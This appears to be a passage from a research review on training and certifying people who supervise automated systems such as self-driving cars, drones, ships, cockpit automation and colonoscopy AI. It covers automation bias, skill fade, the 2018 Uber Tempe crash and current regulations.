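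None of these experiments followed people for months, so they don't show how long the benefits of training last, which matters most for Luis. His robot fails about 1.5 times a year, so a training day that staged each of its five failures once would show him as many failures as three years of work. Reichenbach and colleagues' participants kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses, but Luis would go back to a robot that almost never fails, and his checking might fade again. Regular refreshers would be a sensible precaution, though these experiments don't show how often he needs one.

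### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results don't fit easily with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The conclusion holds if "prevented" means "eliminated", because some people followed wrong advice after every kind of training. They included two of the 44 people whom the same aid had already misled that day. Both had seen 20 correct diagnoses in between. None of the 22 people who had seen only five correct diagnoses followed the wrong advice, but a group that small could easily have no errors even if the true rate were 10%.

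The sentence is wrong if it means that training makes no difference. Explaining the errors cut the number of wrong instructions followed by about a third, and experiencing a matching failure cut the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis by about three quarters. Manzey co-wrote the review and helped run several of these experiments, so the sentence probably means that training can't eliminate the problem.

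The claim is better supported for instructions than for training. Telling people that an aid can fail, or displaying a reminder to verify, had little or no effect. Describing the errors helped more, but only when the aid gave wrong advice, not when it was silent. Letting people experience a failure worked best, as long as the later failure was of the same kind.

All of this evidence comes from students who had at most a few hours' experience with the aid. Professionals might learn less from one staged failure because they have seen the system work so many times, or they might learn more because they understand the harm such a failure could cause.

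### Practising the takeover

A supervisor who notices a problem must also be able to take over well. Wang and colleagues trained 48 people who had held a driving licence for less than a year to take over from a car with Level 3 automation. In such a car, the driver can do other things but must take control when the system prompts them.

A baseline group of 16 learned only how to operate the system. Another 16 also discussed real crashes, the system's limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal duties. The last 16 did all of this and also learned to stop what they were doing and scan the scene, switch off the automation, then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They practised this sequence four times, with feedback on their speed and accuracy.

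In the test, the drivers did mental arithmetic or a memory task on a screen until a voice told them to take over. They heard it either 6 or 10 seconds before they reached roadworks or thick fog. Both trained groups took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group. At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car covers about 27 metres in that time.

Practice made drivers no faster than discussion alone did. Drivers who practised stayed an average of 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group and reported a lower workload, but their lane-keeping wasn't significantly better than that of drivers who only had the discussion.

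The drivers who practised may have taken over faster partly because they looked at the task screen less before the voice spoke. They spent 23 percentage points less of their time looking at it than the baseline group did, and they completed fewer of the tasks. They may have learned to watch the road more than they learned to take over quickly. That's probably safer, but it gives up some of the benefit of a car that lets people look away.

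The experimenters tested everyone on the same visit as the training, so the results don't show whether the gains last. The car also announced every takeover by voice. A driver who has learned to respond quickly to an announcement has not necessarily learned to notice when the car makes a mistake without warning, which Luis has to do.

### Learning where to look

Hazard-perception training teaches drivers to recognise situations that could turn dangerous, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. In the simulator study *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles* (2024), novices who got this training on top of lessons about the system's limits took over better in hazardous traffic. The combination may help because a driver who knows that the car handles pedestrians badly can still look up too late if they don't expect one.

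Other kinds of training also change where people look. In Wang and colleagues' study, drivers who practised takeovers spent 5.5 percentage points more of their time looking at the roadside and sky than drivers who only had the discussion, perhaps because the takeover they rehearsed began with scanning. In the Japanese experiment, drivers who had learned how the system works paid more attention to the car's status displays than other drivers did.

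A status display is useful when the system can detect the problem. In Chan and colleagues' ship study, the main display kept showing the correct course as the ship turned away from it, so the navigators needed to learn to look elsewhere. Instructors therefore have to work out which failures the system can and can't report, and teach people where to look for each kind.

### Practice that adapts to the trainee

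Researchers have proposed more training methods for drone supervisors than they have tested. *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-phase course for soldiers who supervise a swarm of surveillance drones. The trainee first learns which tasks the drones can do alone in simple, complex, stable and fast-changing situations. The trainee then works through scenarios in which the situation changes and the drones need more or less help. Finally, the trainee plans and runs simulated missions, decides how closely to work with the drones at each point, and learns whether those choices were right.

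This course tries to teach projection more directly than most, because trainees have to foresee when the drones will need help. It also includes situations that get easier, so that trainees practise handing control back. Stensrud and colleagues planned experiments with the course but reported no results.

Another approach is to let software adjust the help that each trainee gets. Lin, Byeon and Hwang, in *Multidimensional Skill Training for Human Users via Shared Control*, presented such a system for drone pilots in January 2026. It blends the pilot's commands with those of an autopilot:

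command = α × pilot's input + (1 − α) × autopilot's input

The pilot has full control when α is 1, and the autopilot does when α is 0. The software divides flying into sub-skills and scores the pilot on each by comparing their control movements with an expert's. It helps a lot with sub-skills the pilot is bad at and little with those they have mastered. The software uses only three levels of help because earlier research found that people get confused when the level varies continuously.

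The idea could also suit supervisors, since someone may be quick to notice a jam but poor at judging how long to wait. So far, Lin and colleagues have applied it only to manual flying with simulated pilots. The drones followed their planned paths more closely with this help than with none, or with help based on a single overall score. But how closely a drone follows its path reflects the combined performance of the pilot and the autopilot. To find out whether people learn from the help, researchers would have to train real people and then test them without it.

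## Does a supervisor need to be able to do the task by hand?

Lin and colleagues' software teaches people to fly a drone by hand, which many drone supervisors rarely do. Whether they have to learn it anyway makes a big difference to the cost of training. According to Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, the US Department of Defense has changed its drone training little as automation has advanced. Pilots usually learn to control an aircraft directly at a general flight school before they train on a particular drone, even if that drone flies itself between points on a map.

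The argument for manual training goes back to Bainbridge, who held that supervisors need manual skill to take over and working knowledge to judge the system. The need for skill is most obvious when supervisors must grab the controls. Atlantico's *Les «conducteurs de sécurité» à bord des robotaxis Uber* (2026) raises the worry that robotaxi safety drivers, who may have only seconds to take the wheel, will lose their skills if they only watch. As for judging the system, the students in a study by Reichenbach and colleagues had to pass a test of manual fault-finding, and they seldom followed the aid's wrong advice.

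The opposing view is that supervising is a separate job, which instructors can teach directly in less time. A drone supervisor chooses routes, reads displays and decides when to step in. An hour with a joystick teaches little of that and may even instil habits that get in the way. Reynolds's study fits this view, as pilots did not supervise drones significantly better than non-pilots.

The engineer Mary Cummings's framework can support either answer. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) describes it as a sequence in which people first master basic skills, which frees their attention for learning rules, then knowledge, and finally expertise. If people have to follow that order, a supervisor who skips the basic skills may never become an expert. But Cummings also argues that skills are the easiest part to automate and that people are most useful in situations that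 involve expertise and uncertainty, which suggests spending the training time on those situations instead.

### The Duke drone experiment

Cummings and other researchers at Duke tested the two views on people from the university. In the scenario, an earthquake had partly destroyed a building with a nuclear reactor. Participants had a map of the walls and doors, and had to fly a drone through the building, find a control panel, read the reactor's state from it and bring the drone back. After they read the panel, they heard an explosion, and the researchers changed the layout so that the drone could not leave the way it came in. The participants had to work out what had changed and plan a new way out.

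| Training | Controls used in the mission | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | Joysticks | $40 |
| Manual and supervisory | Waypoints on a map | $50 |
| Supervisory only | Waypoints on a map | $25 |

The pay reflected how long the training took, so it gives a rough idea of how much an employer could save by leaving out the joystick training.

The researchers expected waypoints to work better than joysticks as long as nothing went wrong. They also expected manual training to make no difference to waypoint users in normal conditions but to help them in an emergency. This last prediction is close to Bainbridge's argument.

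The training had up to six modules, with multiple-choice tests and practice flights. Duke University's *Training Overview* marks two of these, on navigation and handling emergencies, as not applicable to the group that learned only to supervise. The emergency module covered the limits of the drone's automation and how to spot obstacles with its camera. So the people trained in both modes seem to have had an advantage besides joystick practice, and would be expected to cope better with the explosion.

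Kim (2018) reported in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* that, as expected, people who learned only to supervise outperformed those who learned and used only manual control, but the group with both kinds of training did surprisingly badly. Kim concluded that extra training can degrade the skills people already have.

*The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, a later article by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, makes a weaker claim about the interfaces. People with the supervisory interface tended to complete the task more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way because the experiment was small. Duke planned to recruit 36 people, or 12 per group if it divided them equally. With groups of that size, a standard exact test wouldn't find a significant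 difference even if 11 people in one group succeeded and only 6 in another.

Zhou and colleagues also fitted hidden Markov models, which infer a person's strategy from their sequence of visible actions. The results suggested that people with both kinds of training were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than people who had learned only to supervise. This is more specific than a low score, but it doesn't show why they behaved that way.

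One plausible reason is mode confusion, in which an operator loses track of which mode a system is in, or acts as if it were in another. The waypoint interface made this possible because, according to Duke University's *Interface Overview*, a button launched an "inspection mode" with detailed control of the drone. Someone with joystick training might use that mode to nudge the drone around an obstacle when drawing a new route would be quicker. An operator trained only to supervise would have fewer habits to choose between.

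People who learned both interfaces may have done badly for other reasons. Their session was longer, so they may have been tired, or they may have remembered each interface less well. They may also have trusted the automation less, and Zhou and colleagues say the role of trust still needs study. To separate these explanations, the researchers could give another group the same amount of extra training, all of it on waypoints. If that group also did badly, learning the joysticks would not be the cause.

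The experiment is also a poor test of whether a supervisor needs manual skill for a takeover. People trained in both modes flew the mission with waypoints, so they never had to take over with the joysticks they had practised on. They had also done only a few modules of manual training, while Bainbridge was writing about operators with years of manual work. The result is better evidence against the common compromise of giving supervisors a little manual training on the assumption that it will do no harm.

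### When the aid picks the wrong target

A second study, *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019), looked at a job in which the difficult part is judging what the drone has found. Operators used drones to search for targets, with different amounts of automation and training. At the lowest level of automation, they searched the images themselves. At the highest, software showed them its best guess at a target, which was occasionally wrong.

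Skill-based training, the basic kind that employers are tempted to drop when they automate, didn't affect search time. But novices who had this training and used the automated search misclassified more targets, which Cummings and colleagues took as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators made significantly fewer of these mistakes when the software was wrong.

Training may have made people more likely to accept bad advice by getting them used to a system that worked. In the Japanese driving experiment, a short practice drive without any failures raised people's trust in the car, and basic drone training may do the same. Alternatively, novices may have kept part of their attention on the skills they had just learned and had less left for the images. Both explanations are guesses, and each would need its own test.

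Experience seemed to help where basic training didn't, but the experienced operators may have differed from the novices in other ways, as the screeners did from the students in the baggage study. If experience was the cause, it probably helped by teaching the operators something about judging targets, since a person can know how to handle a drone without being able to tell whether the shape in a picture is a truck.

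This suggests that the answer depends on the task, because manual training should help a supervisor most when it exercises the same judgments as supervising. A radiologist who reads scans unaided is practising the judgment needed to check an AI, whereas a drone pilot who practises holding a steady height is not learning how to check a target.

### Learning with the autopilot on

If supervisors need manual skill, an instructor has to decide whether to let the automation help while they learn. Blitch (2012), in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, tested this on 20 students with no flying experience, using a US Air Force simulator of the Predator drone. Over four sessions, the students practised slowing down, turning and descending, 20 times each, and then tried to land five times.

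For half of the students, an autopilot handled the throttle and the pitch of the nose during the turns, so they only had to bank the aircraft. Everyone did the other exercises and the landings without help. When landing, the students who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct angle of descent, with an average error of 186 on the simulator's scale, compared with 124 for the others. Descending at the right angle depends on throttle and pitch, which they had practised less. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they lined up with the runway, and nobody landed well enough to meet the simulator's standard.

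Blitch concluded that the autopilot had interfered with learning, but the groups may not have been equal at the start. In the first exercise, before anyone had any help, the students who would go on to train manually met the standard in an average of 5.7 of their 20 attempts, compared with 1.3 for the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Blitch treated the groups as equivalent, but it is large enough that it could account for much of the later gap in the landings.

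Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Blitch describes experiments by Clegg and colleagues in which novices learned to run a simulated orange juice pasteuriser. Automation helped them at first, but the advantage disappeared as they practised. When the researchers removed the automation for the final test, performance fell among people who had received it automatically during training. Neither withdrawing the automation gradually nor switching it at random between parts of the job prevented the fall.

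A likely explanation is that learners remember more when practice is fairly difficult, even if they perform worse at the time. An instructor who judges trainees by how they do with the automation on would therefore overestimate how much they had learned.

### What airline pilots forget

People who have learned to do a job by hand may lose the skill while a machine does the job for them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The pilots flew in a full simulator with various parts of the automation turned off.

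The pilots' hand-flying had held up well, although few of them practised it fully. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to maintain their skills, but only two also turned off the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. When they flew without either, the pilots rarely left their course. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned height in about 10% of cases during the arrival. They had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they were more than 10 knots off their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

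Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All had learned this in their early training, but none still practised it. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But they began to lose track of the next steps. Four didn't set the course for the final approach, seven misplaced the point where a pilot has to give up on landing by miles, and three went below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

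The researchers also broke some instruments and disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but many didn't follow it up. Five of the 16 never compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all but one pilot followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, and the rest had between 4 and 13.

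Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to keep a mental picture of the flight, "rely on it, and update it". This is very close to what Endsley calls situation awareness. So the pilots did badly at the part of manual flying that they also needed for supervising. A pilot who can't say what the aircraft should do next is poorly prepared to notice when the computer does something else.

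The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier and some may never have been good at this. The job was also harder in the simulator than on a real flight, because the second pilot was an actor who did as asked but offered no advice. In an airliner, a colleague would probably have pointed out at least some of these errors.

Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their skill at scanning the instruments and moving the controls had barely faded, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

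The airline pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, and were supposed to check the computer's work as they flew. Casner and colleagues thought this checking might keep the pilots' thinking skills fresh if they really did it. To see if they did, an experimenter asked every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the automation on, and 7% of the time with the autopilot and flight director both off.

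Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with 16 pilots the real value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight and lost their skills as a result. But the researchers measured wandering and errors on the same day, so the pilots may instead have made mistakes because they weren't concentrating.

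### Colonoscopy after AI

Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies provide a larger test of whether skill fades. The AI marks possible growths in the bowel on the video as the doctor moves the camera. Researchers judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The centres turned the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Their detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a fall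 of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Two other studies found no such decline. In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes along each row of the table are comparable.

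| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas stayed good at it.

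The Polish figures are hard to read as a loss of skill because detection fell even in examinations with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same AI system raised detection by about 20%. If nothing else had changed, examinations with AI should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients, up from 28.4%, but they found them in 25.3%. Perhaps the doctors got worse even with the AI's help, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free places to take more patients off their waiting lists. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that affects who is on a waiting list.

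Budzyń and colleagues also had no comparison centres without AI and no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The fall in adenoma detection varied a lot between doctors and centres, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same. Even if the decline was real, three months is a short time to forget a skill after 27 years, particularly when the doctors were still practising it on the days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the decline to doctors becoming less motivated and focused when the AI was off. That would be a problem for patients, but it would be more a change in habits than a loss of ability, and extra practice might not fix it.

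Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. The Japanese results don't fit this explanation well, since that centre also did examinations with and without AI during the same period. The Norwegian study was also too imprecise to rule out a loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

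*Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review of medical AI, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Given this and the results from Norway and Japan, a lasting loss of skill among trained doctors is possible but not well supported.

Beginners may be at more risk, because they could fail to acquire the skill at all. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that got AI and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that it could hide gaps in their skill until it is removed. Even the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so their results don't show whether people should learn with AI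 from the first day.

### How often to practise

There is no well-tested interval for refresher training. The 1971 experiment shows that thinking skills had faded after four months without flying, but not when they began to fade. American rules allow pilots up to six months away before they lose the right to fly on instruments, and almost two years before they lose the right to fly by sight without passengers. Casner and colleagues think these rules reflect the early research, because they are stricter about flying that takes more thought. Still, six months is longer than the four months after which researchers had already found a significant loss.

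What people practise probably matters as much as how often they practise. Casner and colleagues think that hand-flying with the flight director on is not enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, because the display already shows the pilot what to do. They recommend some practice with it off, and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosing faults. The seven pilots whose airline refresher courses at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the broken instruments than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such courses repeat a few familiar failures, which would fit Bahner and colleagues' finding that people learn to catch the kind of failure they have met before.

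Pilots could also practice on ordinary flights by working out where the aircraft should go next before the computer does. This costs almost nothing, but Casner and colleagues doubt that people can keep it up with a system that seldom fails. They think computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain the thinking skills, which would make refreshers much cheaper than time in a full cockpit simulator.

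Supervisors like Hanna have little hand skill to lose, since placing a waypoint takes one click. Most of her job is the kind of thinking that faded in the pilots, and she last supervised the robot ten months ago. It would be reasonable to give her a few simulated runs before her next shift, including some where the robot stays stuck and some where it frees itself. The four-month figure for pilots may not apply to people who supervise robots in tunnels. Her employer could get a better estimate by retesting supervisors after, for example, one, three and six months away and seeing when their scores start to drop.

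## How are supervisors trained and qualified in practice?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had passed a three-week course that included practice with pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, gives an unusually detailed account of how a company trained and managed a supervisor.

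### The Tempe crash

Uber hired the operator in June 2017. Trainees spent the first week on company policies and on driving the car by hand. In the second week they practised on a closed track, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. They also learned the system's limits, and how to sit with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. After a written test and a driving test, they spent a third week on public roads with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready.

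By the night of the crash, the operator had also taken refresher classes and completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times with the car driving itself, a total of about 820 miles. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her an award for her performance in late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On her first lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. On the second lap, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her correctly or predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator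 instead. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's driving experience and knowledge of the system were not factors. It named her distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. More of the same training would probably have made little difference, because she had already learned to scan for pedestrians like this one but wasn't doing so.

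Uber could have found this out earlier, because every test car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. With so few checks, nobody could tell how many other operators were breaking the ban. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

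About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person's job was to label unusual events on a laptop, but they could also spot a hazard or remind the operator to watch the road. After the cut, the operator had to do the labelling too, on a tablet.

The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which called for a longer training course. It asked NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars and to check that each had safeguards such as adequate monitoring of its operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test, to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the association of state vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same,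 and Uber to finish setting up its safety management system.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also introduced at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, yearly recertification and a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat. These changes addressed the causes of the crash much more directly than a longer course alone would have. But Uber made them all at once, while also cutting its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so no one could tell from its later record which of them mattered.

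### Guidance and rules for test drivers

Companies that test self-driving cars can follow two guides, both voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued the first version of its guidance, J3018, in 2015. According to the NTSB, that version covered operator training and oversight but set no performance criteria or test procedures. SAE revised J3018 in December 2020. In 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, issued a guide to selecting, training and overseeing test drivers.

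Pennsylvania wrote its own guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash. Companies that wanted to test above 25 mph had to put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. The crash is a reason to doubt that these options are equivalent, since an operator working alone, however well trained, has no colleague to notice if they look at a phone. All six companies testing in the state in 2019 chose to use two operators.

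California has binding rules, which it overhauled on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a test driver must have held a licence for three years, have a fairly clean driving record and have no conviction for drink or drug driving in the past ten years. The driver must also complete a company-run course, which must include lessons at the wheel on what the system can and can't do, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

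The sections on test drivers set no minimum number of hours and no pass mark. They require the driver to have situational awareness or to be actively monitoring the car, but don't require the company to check this with a camera or a second person. After training, the main ongoing check is of the person's driving record. Uber's course before the crash already covered nearly everything that California now requires, so a company could comply and still repeat Uber's mistakes.

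California also changed what companies have to report. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies no longer report every "disengagement", which included test drivers taking over for safety, and instead report each time a test driver took over because the system failed. These reports give the state some information about the car but little about the driver. Neither kind of report could be used to calculate a driver's sensitivity or specificity, because both leave out the times when the driver didn't take over.

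### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Driverless cars often have a person supporting them remotely. The California DMV distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time, and remote assistants, who advise the car or give it a new goal when it meets a situation it can't handle. A remote assistant's job is closer to placing a waypoint for a tunnel robot than to driving.

Both need training in the driving system, in their tools and in when to pass a problem to someone else. The company must assess them and may assign them only the types of task they are certified for. For example, someone certified to guide a car around roadworks might not be allowed to handle a police roadblock. Certifying people by task fits the evidence on training better than a general certificate would, because people who learn to catch one kind of failure often miss another.

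The company designs both the course and the assessment. California requires the assessment to show whether a person is ready for a type of task, but sets no pass mark or retesting interval. The remote assistance rules mostly cover responding to a car's requests for help, but a car that has misinterpreted a scene may not send one. California's definition of a remote assistant includes people who tell the car that it needs to stop safely, so some of them may have to notice a problem that the car has not detected. The rules don't specifically require a company to test this ability.

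The other requirements differ between the two jobs. Remote drivers need a state permit and three years with a licence, and their employers must assess the risk of fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the new rules set no such limit for remote drivers of cars. Remote assistants need only a valid licence, and the California State Assembly confirmed with the DMV that it can be a foreign one. Companies can therefore hire assistants abroad, though Bot Auto has committed to keeping its assistants in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*).

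Well-trained assistants also can't help much if there are too few of them. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Regulators can check the 30-second limit more easily than most of the training requirements. Companies still choose how many assistants to employ and only have to describe how they decide.

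Germany has put more weight on formal qualifications. Its 2021 law on driverless vehicles created the job of technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off. Detailed rules adopted in 2022 required an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. An engineer may understand the system's limits sooner, but a degree is an indirect measure of skill at supervising. In Chan and colleagues' study, navigators with degrees did better than those without, but not necessarily because of their education. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

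In the United Kingdom, a code of practice for automated vehicle trials recommends that companies train their safety drivers and operators, and leaves the design of the training largely to them. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensing scheme for companies that run vehicles with no person in charge on board. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

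### The job in Singapore and London

Safety operators in Singapore object to the idea that they "sit there and do nothing", according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). They give feedback on the vehicle's performance and learn to drive with the steering wheel on the left (Singapore's ordinary cars have it on the right). Even an experienced taxi driver must therefore relearn some manual skills before taking over in an emergency. Many future operators may be taxi drivers. CNA's *Career conversion programmes, up to S$1,600 in training incentives* (2026) describes government support for taxi and private-hire drivers who retrain as autonomous vehicles arrive. Some programmes cover up to 90% of salaries.

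London's first self-driving taxis, bookable through Uber, also started with a safety driver ready to take control. *Self-driving taxis signal changing role for professional drivers* (Salisbury, 2026) quotes the head of the insurer Zego, who thinks the industry may have to reconsider what a driver is. This is an insurer's view of the job's future, though, and operators would know better what a shift is like.

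Giving feedback on the vehicle may also help operators stay attentive, because they have to follow what the car does in order to describe it. Airline pilots might stay engaged in a similar way by working out the next step before the computer does. But typing feedback while the car is moving could distract the operator, as the NTSB feared with Uber's tablet.

### Drone crews and ships

In the United States, people who fly small drones for work must pass a written test and then take online training every two years. They don't have to show an examiner that they can fly or handle a drone failure. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's sight that would make companies responsible for training their own staff, who would not need pilot certificates.

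Ships' officers face much stricter requirements. Under the international convention on seafarers' training, they need time at sea and proof of competence, and must renew their certificates every five years. But the convention covers people who serve on board. It doesn't settle whether a year in an onshore control room should count as sea time, or what someone who has never been to sea would need to learn.

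The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, is developing a code for autonomous ships that also covers ships run from shore. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due in May 2026, and a mandatory one is due by July 2030 and would take effect in 2032. Until then, each country can decide how much to require of remote operators.

A workshop with 60 navigation students shows that a certificate for them should test whether they can notice a false GPS position. In *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam put the students in groups on a simulated ship's bridge and made the displayed GPS position drift by 300 metres every two minutes, as if someone were faking the signal. The students took 8 minutes on average to notice, by which time the position was wrong by 1.2 kilometres. They could have seen the error earlier because the radar picture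 no longer matched the coastline on the chart, but several groups didn't think of other instruments they could check. In another exercise, when the ship lost its rudder and engines, students could detect it within seconds.

An exam that included only the second kind of failure would pass people who miss the first. Palbar Misas and colleagues expect experienced mariners would have reacted sooner to the drift, but they didn't test any, and many of the qualified officers in Chan and colleagues' study missed a similar fault.

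### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many systems that don't move, such as software that ranks job applicants. It requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The maker must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

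Authority is a useful addition, since a recruiter who recognises that the software has rejected a good candidate can't intervene if only a manager may change the result. The other requirements are vague, because the Act sets no course length, exam or retest for overseers. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Explaining it to Skitka's students reduced some of their errors but not others.

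These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products the EU already regulates.

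### Fixed standards or flexible rules

The table compares Uber's programme before the crash with some of the present rules.

| | Experience | Course | Test | Later checks | Response to system failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber before the crash | 1 to 3 years' driving | 3 weeks | Written and driving | Refreshers, occasional video | Practice with road hazards |
| California, test drivers | Licence for 3 years | Company's own | None specified | Driving record | Practice with road hazards |
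| California, remote drivers | Licence for 3 years | Company's own, by task | Company's own, by task | Driving record | Not specified |
| California, remote assistants | Valid licence | Company's own, by task | Company's own, by task | Licence still valid | Not specified |
| US, small drones | None | None required | Written | Online training every 2 years | Written questions only |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 | Not specified | "Necessary" training | None specified | None specified | Not specified |

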